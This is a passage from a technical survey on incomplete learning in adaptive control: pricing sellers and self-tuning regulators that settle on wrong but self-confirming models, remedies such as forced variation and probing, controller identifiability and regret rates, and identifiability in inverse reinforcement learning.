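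An estimate will almost never land on exactly 1, so something must pull it there. Write $g$ for the gap between the estimate and 1, which is also the next control, and $J$ for the sum of squared controls so far. The least-squares update then becomes

$$g_{t+1} = g_t\left(1 + \frac{g_t(\theta - \hat\theta_t) + \varepsilon_t}{J_t}\right).$$

The true $\theta$ enters only through a term multiplied by the gap. When the gap is small, that term is negligible and noise alone determines the factor by which the gap grows or shrinks. Suppose $J$ is 6, and the noise is $+3$ in one period and $-3$ in the next. The gap grows by half and then shrinks by half, ending at three quarters of its original size. So shocks that sum to zero still bring the estimate closer to 1. The next controls are smaller, so they add even less to $J$, and $\theta$ has even less influence. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some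 People Never Learn, Rationally*, call this kind of pull a "stochastic ratchet effect".

Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the sum of squared controls grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. The sum is proportional to the Fisher information collected so far, with a constant that depends on the noise. It can stay finite even if the controls never reach zero. For example, if the controls fall as $1/t$, their squares add up to about 1.64, but if they fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum diverges.

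Their Theorem 1 shows that the estimate converges to the uninformative value with positive probability. It holds for any other value of $\theta$, provided the noise is Gaussian and the control rule is monotone in the estimate, with a slope bounded away from zero and infinity. The theorem does not give the size of that probability, and the 20% comes from the example. In Keskin and Zeevi's model, the controls can take any value, so the controller can get stuck even when its range has no edge. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had shown in 1982 that a certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck at the edge of its permitted range, which made the problem look like a side effect of having an edge.

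A seller can stay stuck even when buyers' tastes change. Keskin and Zeevi prove that bounded fluctuation in $\theta$ does not prevent the trap, provided $\theta$ eventually stays on one side of the uninformative value and away from it. When they made $\theta$ cycle between 2.5 and 4.5, the estimate again settled at 1 on 20% of paths. A seller that offers almost no discount cannot notice that buyers have become nearly twice as sensitive to discounts. When $\theta$ followed a random walk, which can wander back towards 1, the share of paths that settled at 1 rose to about 45%. When $\theta$ instead drifted slowly away from 1 without limit, the estimate kept track of it on more than 96% of paths.

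### Ways out

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use prior knowledge. If the seller in the first example knows that $\theta$ is at least 1.5 and restricts its estimates to that range, the later controls never fall below 0.5. Each one adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squares, so the sum diverges. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1 whenever the permitted range excludes the uninformative value.

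Sometimes the seller's costs are enough to rule out the uninformative price. In one pricing model, demand is $kp^{-\theta}$, where $k$ is known and $\theta$ is the elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. At a price of 1, demand is $k$ whatever the elasticity, so the seller learns nothing about elasticity from sales at that price. The profit-maximising price is $c\theta/(\theta-1)$, where $c$ is the cost of producing a unit. If $c$ is 1 or more, the best price is always above 1, so the seller will not get stuck at the uninformative price. If $c$ is 0.5, a seller that estimates the elasticity at 2 will charge exactly 1 and stop learning. When costs do not rule out the uninformative price, the seller can exclude it only by already knowing that the usual price is wrong, which is a large part of what the seller wants to find out.

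Another remedy is to force prices to vary. In *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, den Boer and Zwart (2014) consider a seller that knows neither the overall level of demand nor its slope. They prove that certainty-equivalent prices can miss the best price with positive probability. In their proof, the price gets stuck at the highest permitted level. They say a manager would simply raise that limit, but their simulations suggest that the price can also get stuck between the lowest and highest permitted levels.

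Their *controlled variance pricing* uses the certainty-equivalent price unless it falls too close to the average of all past prices. In that case, the seller picks the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the average. This keeps the variance of the first $t$ prices above $ct^{\alpha-1}$, where the seller chooses the constants $c$ and $\alpha$. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha$ just above one half, the interval extends 0.22 on either side of the average after 100 periods and 0.07 after 10,000. Since the interval keeps shrinking, prices can still converge to the best one.

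The regret after $T$ periods is at most of the order

$$T^{\alpha} + T^{1-\alpha}\log T.$$

The first term comes from the forced variation and the second from estimation errors. Choosing $\alpha$ just above one half makes the regret grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate in several related problems. It is also the slower of the two rates that Wang, Lee and their co-authors obtained, for a similar reason. A seller who charges a constant price, even the best one, cannot separate the level of demand from its slope.

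den Boer and Zwart tested the method on 10,000 random markets for each of six demand models. The rival was a policy by Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong that alternates between scheduled test prices and certainty-equivalent ones. After 1,000 periods, controlled variance pricing had the lower average loss in five of the six. With yes-or-no purchases and a logistic demand curve, it lost 2.5% to 2.8% of the ideal revenue, depending on $c$, against 6.8% to 8.7% for the rival. With linear demand and Gaussian noise, the best version of the rival won, with 1.5% against 2.6%. The comparison is only indicative, since nobody tuned the test prices.

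Keskin and Zeevi propose a remedy that always follows the certainty-equivalent rule. The seller holds each control fixed for a window of periods, then estimates $\theta$ from that window alone. A window ending in period $t$ lasts at least $\nu \log t / x^2$ periods, where $\nu$ is a constant, so a weaker control $x$ gets a longer window. In their simulation, every estimate after the first window has a standard error below 0.1, whatever the control was, so an estimate near 1 cannot last when the true value is 2.5. On more than 95% of paths, the error eventually fell below 5%.

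Keskin and Zeevi call this limited memory, but in a market that does not change, the waiting matters more than the forgetting, because the long windows would make the sum of squares diverge even if the seller kept all its old data. Forgetting becomes useful when $\theta$ drifts and old sales data become misleading. Without experiments, learning can take a long time. With the settings from their simulation, a window at a control of 1.5 lasts about 760 periods, while one at 0.1 lasts over 300,000. A seller that comes close to the trap will get out, but perhaps not before the shop closes. Forced variation seems better for most sellers, since its cost is small and comes on a known schedule.

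### Choosing to stop

None of these remedies calculates the value of information. Exact dual control does, but Rothschild showed that even this optimal policy can settle permanently on the wrong price. In his model, the seller chooses from a finite set of prices. A few unlucky trials can make a better price look so poor that trying it again would cost more than it is likely to bring in, so the seller stops trying it and never discovers the mistake.

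With a continuous range of prices the result is less obvious, because the seller can run a cheap test by moving its price slightly. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, proved that learning can stop even then. His seller knows that one of two linear demand curves is correct. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, work through a numerical example of this kind, in which a customer buys at price $p$ with probability

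$$1.4 - 0.9p \quad \text{or} \quad 0.8 - 0.3p.$$

The first curve describes buyers who are sensitive to price, and the best price for them is 0.78. The second describes less sensitive buyers, and the best price is 1.33. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of the customers buy in either case.

Harrison and colleagues first consider a myopic seller, which updates its belief by Bayes' rule but maximises only the expected revenue from the next customer. It prices as if the average of the two curves were the true one. If it gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, its best price is 1 and its belief stops changing. They also show that, with linear curves, a belief that starts on one side of two thirds can never cross to the other, so a seller that starts with even odds always gets stuck if the second curve is true. If the first is true, their formula gives a 50% chance of getting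 stuck. The overall chance is therefore 75%, far higher than in Keskin and Zeevi's example.

A seller who also cares about later customers may gain from testing a different price. At the critical belief, a price of $1+h$ costs $0.5h^2$ in expected revenue from the current customer. When $h$ is small, the information gained is also proportional to $h^2$, so a smaller test does not give more information per unit of revenue lost. Whether a small test is worthwhile depends on the *discount factor*, the weight on each customer's revenue relative to the previous customer's. For these two curves, an approximate solution of the Bellman equation near the critical belief gives a break-even discount factor of about 0.91, below which no small test is worthwhile. A discount factor of 0.91 is equivalent to a 9% chance that each customer is the last, so the case against small tests applies more to a stall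 that is about to close than to an established shop.

Loertscher and McLennan generalize the argument to any finite number of possible parameter values. They give conditions under which a trap that catches a myopic learner also catches an optimal one with a small enough positive discount factor. They also explain why great patience removes the trap. When the discount factor is close to 1, prices near the uninformative one are generally not worth charging, so the optimal price must jump from one side of that price to the other as the belief changes. In a second example from Harrison and colleagues, with logistic demand curves, even the myopic price makes such a jump, from 0.87 to 3.12. This skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the myopic seller happens to learn quickly.

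According to Loertscher and McLennan, an uninformative price can naturally exist when there are only two outcomes, such as sale and no sale, but would usually require a coincidence when there are more. They note an exception that fits the shop with its usual price. A seller that has long charged one price, perhaps because the law fixed it, has already ruled out every demand curve that does not match its sales at that price. The remaining curves all predict nearly the same sales there, so the price has become nearly uninformative.

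In a more general setting, Easley and Kiefer (1988) find in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* that beliefs converge, though not always to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in only some problems.

### What ignorance costs

*The ignorant monopolist redux* shows that a seller maximising discounted profits may learn only about demand close to the price it settles on. If that price is the best one, the seller loses no profit by not knowing the rest of the curve. In the two-curve example, however, the seller is stuck at a price of 1, when the best price is either 0.78 or 1.33. The table shows the results per 100 customers, assuming that people buy whenever the price is no higher than what the product is worth to them. Buyers' surplus is that worth minus the price, added up over all purchases.

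| | Sensitive buyers | Less sensitive buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Best price for the seller | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Sales at the best price | 70 | 40 |
| Sales at a price of 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in revenue from being stuck at 1 | −4.4 | −3.3 |
| Change in buyers' surplus | −13.3 | +15.0 |

A myopic seller with many customers to come loses this revenue by accident. If it starts from even odds, it loses about 5% of its ideal revenue on average, indefinitely, once its belief has settled. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, its total loss after 500 customers equaled the ideal revenue from about 27 customers. Sellers that avoided the trap lost much less. One that always kept its price at least 0.2 away from 1 lost the equivalent of about 7 customers in total, and one that charged 0.5 whenever its belief came near the critical value lost about 4 over 2,000 customers. The myopic seller's calculation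 gives it no reason to run these tests, just as the certainty-equivalent policy of Bozkurt and colleagues never gives up immediate reward to check its estimate.

The optimal seller that stops learning has weighed the value of more information against its cost. If its discount factor is 0.8 and its belief is at the critical value, knowing the true curve would be worth about 0.19 in discounted revenue, or a little over a third of what an average customer brings in. The seller would therefore pay 0.1 for a survey that revealed the curve. But it can learn only from its own prices, and a single test at a price of 0.5 costs 0.125 and leaves considerable doubt. Stopping is still the best decision given what it knows, though it may well be charging the wrong price. Unlike the myopic seller, which needs a better policy, this seller needs a cheaper source of information.

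The seller's reasons make no difference to buyers, who face a price of 1 in both cases. Neither seller takes their surplus into account. Sensitive buyers lose three times as much as the seller does, and 20 out of every 100 customers leave without a product they would have bought at the seller's own best price. Less sensitive buyers gain from the seller's ignorance. At the critical belief, learning the truth would on average raise revenue by 3.7 per 100 customers and lower the surplus of buyers as a group by 5.6.

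*Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* points out that repeat customers benefit if the seller believes demand is very sensitive to price, so they may turn down acceptable offers to create that impression. In the two-curve example, this works only at prices above 1, where a refusal is evidence for the sensitive curve and leads to a lower price. Below 1, sensitive buyers are more likely to buy than the others, so a refusal would raise the price.

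## A self-tuning regulator that confirms a wrong model

A self-tuning regulator estimates a model of its plant while running it, and keeps recomputing its controller as though the latest estimate were exact. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to work by Åström and Wittenmark in 1973. Those early regulators aimed only to keep the output steady and did not penalize the input. When a penalty on the input is added, the same method can settle on a wrong model that keeps being confirmed by the data the regulator collects.

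The seller in the previous section could get stuck because one particular price was uninformative. A regulator with two unknowns is worse off, because every fixed gain leaves something hidden. Take a plant with one state,

$$x' = ax + bu + w,$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target, $a$ is the share of it that carries over to the next step, $b$ is the strength of the input, and $w$ is noise of variance 1. The regulator sets $u = Kx$, so the plant behaves as

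$$x' = (a + bK)x + w.$$

However long the regulator runs with this gain, its data reveal only the sum $c = a + bK$.

Suppose that each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. If the regulator knew $a$ and $b$, it would find its gain from

$$p = 1 + \frac{a^2p}{1+b^2p}, \qquad K = -\frac{abp}{1+b^2p},$$

where $p$ is also the average cost per step. If the truth is $a = b = 1$, the first equation reduces to $p^2 = p + 1$. The lowest possible cost is therefore 1.618, with a gain of −0.618.

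Now suppose that the regulator estimates $a$ at 1.356 and $b$ at 1.5. The same formulas give a gain of −0.711 and a predicted cost of 1.643. With this gain, $c$ is 0.289 in the estimated plant and also in the real one. (To four decimals, the estimate of $a$ is 1.3557 and the gain −0.7113, and both $1.3557 - 1.5 \times 0.7113$ and $1 - 0.7113$ come to 0.289.) The average cost of any gain that keeps the plant stable is

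$$\frac{1+K^2}{1-c^2},$$

which is 1.643 here, about 1.5% above the minimum. The regulator expects to pay 1.643 and does pay 1.643, so neither the readings nor the bill gives it any reason to change its estimate.

That is a mild case. The table gives other estimates that the same true plant would confirm.

| Estimate of $a$ | Estimate of $b$ | Gain $K$ | $c$ in both plants | Average cost | Excess |
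|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 (true) | −0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 | none |
| 1.356 | 1.5 | −0.711 | 0.289 | 1.643 | 1.5% |
| 4.530 | 4.923 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.828 | 13% |
| 0.760 | 0.201 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 2.137 | 32% |
| 0.902 | 0.021 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 5.316 | 229% |

The harmful errors make the input look weak. In the last row, the regulator estimates that its input has almost no effect, so it barely uses the input. The deviations then die away slowly, as they would if the input really were that weak.

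### What closed-loop data cannot show

Engineers often have to measure a process while its regulator is running, because switching the regulator off would be unsafe or would stop production. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) appeared when there was some confusion about whether this could work, since several common methods fail. One of them estimates the plant from the correlation between input and output. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the heater runs hardest when the room is coldest, so the raw correlation suggests that heating makes rooms cold. Ritschel gives a formula for the error in one version of this method. The estimate is a mixture of the plant and the inverse of the controller, and when no outside signal enters the loop, only the controller part is left.

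Methods that predict the next output from past data avoid that mistake, but they cannot get around the sum. In a 1976 conference version of their paper, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström work through the one-state plant. In the notation used here, every pair

$$\hat a = a - \gamma K, \qquad \hat b = b + \gamma$$

fits the data equally well, whatever the number $\gamma$. This is the invisible direction. With $K = -0.711$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it leads from the true plant to the wrong estimate in the example. Knowing $K$ exactly does not help. Nor can the regulator check afterwards whether its data were good enough. Under a fixed linear controller without noise of its own, more complicated plants can fit the same records just as well, so only prior knowledge of the plant's order can settle the question.

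Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Collect everything that multiplies an unknown parameter into a vector, here $z_t = (x_t, u_t)$. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and a constant $\rho > 0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

$$\sum_{s=t}^{t+N-1} z_s z_s^\top \succeq \rho I.$$

In words, the data must vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, within every window. When $u = Kx$, the left-hand side is

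$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & K \\ K & K^2 \end{pmatrix}\sum_s x_s^2,$$

whose determinant is zero. The noise keeps $x$ and $u$ moving forever, but always in the same proportion. Ritschel warns about exactly this: the input can be persistently exciting on its own and the experiment still uninformative, because the controller is too simple.

*Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the continuous-time version of this condition, with an integral in place of the sum. It also gives a weaker condition for methods that remember old data, which requires only that the total since the start eventually exceeds $\rho I$. A regulator that has varied its behaviour enough can then stop varying it, provided the plant does not change.

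### Where a self-tuner can settle

Polderman (1986), in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, found that a regulator generally cannot arrive at the best controller without identifying the plant, even though many different plants share the same best controller. The paper compares two sets of models. The first contains the self-confirming models, which predict the data correctly when the regulator acts on them, such as those in the rows of the table. The second contains the models that lead to the right controller. A self-tuner that stops learning has settled on a model in the first set, and it performs optimally only if that model is also in the second.

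When the input is costly and the plant's state matrix is invertible (in the one-state plant, when $a$ is not zero), the true plant is the only model in both sets. The one-state case takes a few lines. Write $r$ for the price of the input, which has been 1 so far. The best input minimises $ru^2 + p(ax+bu)^2$, the cost of acting plus the cost of the state it leads to. Setting the derivative to zero and substituting $u = Kx$ gives

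$$rK + bpc = 0.$$

Suppose a self-confirming model also leads to the right gain. It then has the same $K$ and $c$ as the true plant, and the same average cost $p$, since $K$ and $c$ determine the cost. With $r = 1$, the equation has only one solution for $b$, $-K/(pc)$, and $a = c - bK$ follows. In the example, $b = 0.618/(1.618 \times 0.382) = 1$, the true value.

Polderman credits the one-state result to Woei Lin, P. R. Kumar and Thomas Seidman, who asked in 1985 whether self-tuning would work for general cost criteria. Polderman's proof assumes a plant without noise but holds for any estimation method. It shows where the estimates can settle but not whether they will, although Polderman adds that with one state they do. Once an estimate reaches the self-confirming set, no closed-loop estimation method moves it, so a regulator that reaches a bad point in the set stays there.

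*Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control* (Campi, 1997) gives an example in which the probability of settling on a wrong model is easy to compute. The regulator is given that $b = 8a/5 - 3/5$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, and the weight on the squared state is 25/24 instead of 1. If it estimates $a = b = 1$, it uses a gain of −5/8, and then $c$ is 3/8 for every candidate plant. New data therefore fit all the candidates equally well, and the least-squares estimate never changes again. Suppose the true values are $a = 0$ and $b = -3/5$, and the regulator starts at $x = 1$ with no input. Its first estimate is $a = b = 1$ whenever the first noise term exceeds 1, which happens in about 16% of runs. In those runs the loss averages 5/3 per step forever, 60% more than the 25/24 it would average with no input.

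*Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) attributes such failures to the complete lack of dual properties in certainty equivalence, which never probes on purpose.

### Three ways to restore identifiability

The most direct remedy is for the regulator to add an outside random signal $\eta$ to its input, so that $u = Kx + \eta$ and the input no longer moves in step with the state. In the main example, adding a signal with a standard deviation of 0.4 for 100 steps would let the regulator estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.25, half its current error. The test would add about 42 to the control cost. Since the wrong gain adds 0.025 per step, fully correcting it would offset the test after about 1,700 steps.

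Switching between regulators also works. Two gains give two sums, $a + bK_1$ and $a + bK_2$, and their difference determines $b$. Theorem 1 of Gustavsson and colleagues implies that two suitably different regulators are enough for one input and one output, and that more are necessary if inputs outnumber outputs. Suppose the regulator in the example switches from −0.711 to −0.6. The true $c$ becomes 0.400, but the model predicts 0.456. About 1,100 readings would separate the two values by two standard errors. Under the wrong model, the switch would raise the average cost from 1.643 to 1.716, so a certainty-equivalent regulator would not make it. In reality, the switch would lower the cost to 1.619.

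A single controller can do the same if it is complicated enough. If the input also depends on the previous reading, $b$ appears separately in the data as the effect of that reading. But the optimal controller for this plant uses only the current state, so the extra complexity is again a form of probing.

The third remedy is prior knowledge of the plant's structure, which requires no change in behaviour. If the regulator is given $a = 1$, it can immediately compute $b = 1$ from a measured $c$ of 0.289 at a gain of −0.711. The prior knowledge has to be right, and the regulator cannot verify it from the data.

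Feedback can also help with estimation. Gustavsson and colleagues looked for the experiment that gives the most accurate estimates while keeping the output variance below a limit. For the first-order systems they analysed, feedback could be part of the best experiment, and in one example no open-loop input did as well except in a degenerate case. Their rule of thumb is to use feedback to make the output as steady as possible, then add a test signal until the output variance reaches the limit. Doing this well requires some prior information about the plant.

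Polderman's proof suggests a different approach, because it shows that self-confirming errors are always pessimistic. A self-confirming model correctly predicts the cost that the regulator incurs, and no controller can bring that cost below the true plant's minimum. Every wrong row in the table predicts a cost above 1.618. Campi uses this logic in a method called "bet on the best", in which the regulator acts on whichever model predicts the lowest cost among those the data have not yet ruled out. If the real cost is higher than predicted, that counts as evidence against the model, and the regulator moves on to another. If the real cost matches the prediction, no remaining model allows a lower one, so the regulator is already performing optimally. Campi proves that a version of this method reaches the minimum long-run average cost for one-state plants, but the proof does not limit the extra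 cost incurred while the regulator is learning.

### Ignorance that does no harm

All these remedies aim at knowing the whole plant, which may be more than the regulator needs. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, asks when the missing knowledge is irrelevant to control. The plant may have many states and inputs, and its matrices $A$ and $B$ depend linearly on a vector of unknown parameters, apart from a known constant part. Fix the optimal gain $K$ and change the parameters slightly in a direction $v$, which changes the matrices by $A[v]$ and $B[v]$. The direction is invisible if

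$$A[v] + B[v]K = 0,$$

because the closed loop then stays exactly as it was. With suitably smooth noise, this is the same as saying that data from the optimal controller carry zero Fisher information about $v$. The direction is harmless if the derivative of the optimal gain in that direction, $DK[v]$, is zero. *Controller identifiability* holds when every invisible direction is harmless:

$$A[v] + B[v]K = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; DK[v] = 0.$$

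The definition covers only small changes, but Liu proves that the condition holds exactly when all sufficiently nearby plants that share the same closed loop under the optimal controller also share that controller.

When the input is penalized and $A$ is invertible, controller identifiability rules out every invisible direction except parameter changes that alter neither matrix. This agrees with Polderman's finding, and it means that the one-state plant lacks controller identifiability. Increasing $b$ along the plant's invisible direction immediately changes the best gain, by about −0.24 per unit of $b$.

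The result changes if the input carries no penalty. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, extend the definition to this case by calling a direction harmless if errors along it have no second-order effect on the cost. When $r = 0$, the equation $rK + bpc = 0$ reduces to $bpc = 0$, so $c = 0$ and the best gain is $-a/b$. The regulator cancels the whole deviation at every step. The invisible changes now scale $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which leaves $-a/b$ unchanged. A regulator that estimates both at 1.5 when both are 1 still uses the best gain, −1.

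Removing the penalty on the input also exposes the wrong model from the main example. With estimates of 1.356 and 1.5, the regulator would use a gain of −0.904 and predict that $c$ is zero. The data would give 0.096 instead, and the regulator would correct its estimates. Without the penalty, the data can confirm a model only if its ratio $a/b$ is right, and a regulator with the right ratio has the right gain. When the input is penalized, the ratio is not enough, because the regulator must weigh the penalty for acting against the effect, and a stronger input has more effect for the same penalty.

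The adaptive controllers of Shen and colleagues rely on a similar freedom. They drive the state to zero with no penalty on the input, whose effect is known, while other parameters are unknown. Shen and colleagues split the parameter error into an excited part, which the data have revealed, and an unexcited part, which has never affected the system. They prove that the state and the excited part go to zero while the unexcited part stays as it was. The remaining error doesn't matter when the only goal is a steady state, because it never disturbs the state.

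Some directions are harmless even when the input is penalized. In one of Liu's examples, a second input acts with unknown strength on a second state whose present value does not affect its next one. This input has nothing to correct, so the best choice is to leave it at zero, whatever its strength. The regulator therefore never learns the strength, but its control is no worse for that.

With several states, a free input is not enough. Vignola and colleagues show that the regulator should also know the directions in which its inputs push the state. In their example, a cart balances a pole and the goal is to minimise the variation in the state. The length of the pole fixes the ratio between the push on the cart and the push on the pole, so a learner that has measured the pole knows the direction of the combined push but not its strength. In simulations of 700,000 steps, this learner's regret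 was consistent with the slow growth the theory predicts. A second learner, which had to estimate the two pushes separately, accumulated regret visibly faster.

### Logarithm or square root

Controller identifiability affects how fast regret grows because it determines whether the regulator must give up some control performance to get the information it needs. Two approximate calculations for the plant with $a = b = 1$ and a penalty on the input show the difference.

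Suppose first that the regulator knows $b$. Ordinary operation then reveals $a$ at no extra cost, and after $t$ steps the estimate has a variance of about $0.85/t$. The loss at each step is proportional to the squared error in the gain, which here gives about $1.8/t$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

$$1.8\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1T\right) \approx 1.8 \log T.$$

Now suppose that it does not know $b$. Learning about the invisible direction requires added variation in the input. If $E$ is the sum of the squared additions, the variation costs about $2.6E$ and leaves a variance of $1/E$ in the estimate of $b$. The remaining error costs about $0.17/E$ at each later step. Over a long run, the total is roughly

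$$2.6E + \frac{0.17\,T}{E}.$$

Too little probing leaves a large error for the rest of the run, and too much adds more to the total than it removes. The best $E$ is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, which makes the total about $1.34\sqrt{T}$.

| Steps | Regret if $b$ is known | Regret if $b$ is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 134 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 1,340 |

The second column leaves out the logarithmic loss from learning the visible direction. Even so, in the main example, probing does much better in the long run than keeping the wrong model, which would lose about 250 over 10,000 steps and 25,000 over a million. In runs shorter than about 2,900 steps, keeping the wrong model loses less than probing.

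Perhaps a cleverer policy could avoid the square root. Liu proves that none can, when the noise is suitably smooth. The theorem concerns plants close to a known nominal one, at a distance of at most a constant times $T^{-1/4}$, and gives the best achievable worst-case regret in three cases:

| At the nominal plant | Regret |
|---|---|
| The optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction | bounded |
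| The gain changes, and controller identifiability holds | proportional to $\log T$ |
| Controller identifiability fails | proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ |

The argument for the last case starts from the nominal controller, which reveals nothing about the invisible direction. Information can come only from departing from it. Write $R$ for the regret. Departures from the truly optimal controller cost regret, so they provide information of order $R$ at most. The optimal controller itself may differ from the nominal one by about $T^{-1/4}$, and over $T$ steps this provides another $\sqrt{T}$ for free. The squared error in the gain is therefore at least of order $1/(R+\sqrt{T})$, and over the whole run it costs at least of order $T/(R+\sqrt{T})$. That cost is part of the regret, so

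$$R\,(R + \sqrt{T}) \ge \text{constant} \times T,$$

which is impossible unless $R$ is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. A regulator that never learns anything and keeps the nominal gain also has a regret of this order, since an error of $T^{-1/4}$ costs about $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step. When controller identifiability fails, then, learning at this scale can improve on not learning by at most a constant factor.

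When the condition holds, Liu achieves logarithmic regret with certainty equivalence and no added probing. The regulator estimates only the visible part of the parameters and updates its gain after periods that double in length. The squared error falls by about half from one period to the next, so each period adds about the same regret. The number of periods grows with $\log T$, and so does the total regret. In a simulation of 16,384 steps, the total parameter error levelled off near the size of the invisible part, while the error in the controller kept falling.

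Vignola and colleagues do not need a known nominal plant. Their regulator starts with rough bounds on the plant and a controller known to be stable, probes for a period that grows only with $\log T$, and then follows certainty equivalence. If controller identifiability holds at the true plant, its expected regret is at most proportional to $\log^2 T$. The corresponding guarantee for nonlinear systems, from Wang, Lee and their co-authors, required the optimal policy to reveal every unknown parameter. Vignola and colleagues say it is an open question whether that requirement can be weakened in the same way.

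The condition separates plants less sharply in practice than in the theorems. Plants that satisfy it can be arbitrarily close to one that does not, and the constant in front of $\log^2 T$ grows without limit as they approach that plant. Vignola and colleagues describe a family in which only one plant fails the condition. Even with that plant removed, and even with no weight on the input, the worst-case regret over the family still grows with $\sqrt{T}$. However, their lower bound has a small constant, and with no weight on the input the bound is negative until about 44 million steps. Conversely, the one-state plant fails the condition at any positive input weight, but when the weight is 0.01 instead of 1, the calculation above gives about $0.02\sqrt{T}$, or 2 units over 10,000 steps, which an engineer would be right to ignore.

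### The question for reward learning

All the regulators so far could see the state that determined their costs. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, removes that advantage and finds that regret can then be bounded, logarithmic, a fractional power of $T$, or fully proportional to $T$. In an example of the last kind, a quantity $h$ counts towards the cost but has no sensor:

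$$h' = \theta z + u + w.$$

The best input depends on $\theta$, which the regulator does not know. The regulator has a noisy reading of $z$, which its input cannot affect, so probing does not help. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the regulator can do no better on average than to treat it as 0, and it loses 0.25 per step forever. Liu also proves that this cannot happen when the cost depends only on the measured outputs and the inputs. In that case regret never has to grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

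A reward learner is often like the regulator without a sensor and has to rely on the person's responses instead. Controller identifiability therefore suggests asking which errors about the person's wishes cannot be detected under the current policy, and whether correcting them would change that policy.

In the living room example from the first section, an assistant that always chooses 21 degrees can't detect that it has mistaken an ideal of 20 for one of 22, and the mistake is harmful. If the assistant instead misjudged how much the occupant dislikes each degree of error, the best setting would stay the same if heating were free. If heating costs money, this misjudgement matters because the assistant has to weigh comfort against the bill.

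The comparison with regulators is an analogy. The theorems in this section assume unknown linear dynamics and a known cost, whereas a reward learner may know the dynamics and have to infer the cost from the person's behaviour, so the theorems give no reason to expect the same rates of regret there. Controller identifiability also concerns what cannot be detected under the optimal policy, but for a learner whose model is already wrong, what matters is what cannot be detected under the policy it is actually running.

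## Inferring a person's goal from a shared task

Control engineers call the problem of inferring an objective from observed behaviour *inverse optimal control*, and computer scientists call it *inverse reinforcement learning*.

Rudolf Kalman raised the question for linear systems in 1964. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it, he asked whether someone who observes optimal behaviour can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost. With one state, the answer is nearly yes. Take the plant $x' = x + u$ plus noise, and a controller that minimises the average of $qx^2 + ru^2$ by using $u = Kx$. The formulas of the previous section, worked backwards, give

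$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{K^2}{1+K}.$$

A gain of −0.618 means that the controller weights the state and the input equally, and a gain of −0.711 means that it weights the state 1.75 times as heavily as the input. The gain does not determine $q$ and $r$ separately, because doubling both leaves it unchanged. The formula can also show that the assumption of optimality is wrong. A gain below −1 overshoots the target at every step and gives a negative ratio, so no cost of this kind explains it.

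Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the problem in 2000 for a finite number of situations and actions, where the answer is far less definite. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. From the rewards that fit, they chose the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward but adds no evidence about what the person wants.

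### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Optimal behaviour usually cannot reveal the constant shift in reward described in the first section. It cannot reveal the scale either, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choice. *Potential shaping* is harder to spot. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

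$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect.

Suppose a person is two streets from home and earns 10 on arriving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 9. Now give the corner between the two streets a potential of 5 and everywhere else 0. The person then earns 4.5 for walking the first street and 5 for the second, and loses 5 for turning back at the corner. The walk is still worth 9. Someone with the first reward, who cares only about being home, always chooses the same route as someone with the second, who enjoys making progress.

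Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much remains hidden when the person is slightly random. Their person picks an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its total value, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the observed probability of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\lambda$ is the known amount of randomness, then for any function $v$ the reward

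$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly this behaviour, where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The behaviour fixes 300 of them, and the other 100 can take any values.

The ambiguity arises because people may often choose an action either because they enjoy it or because it leads somewhere good. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. In the walking example, someone who ignores the future would set off for the corner if the first street earned 4.5, but would have no reason to if only arrival earned a reward. The two situations must differ substantially, or small errors in the estimated behaviour will cause large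 errors in the inferred reward.

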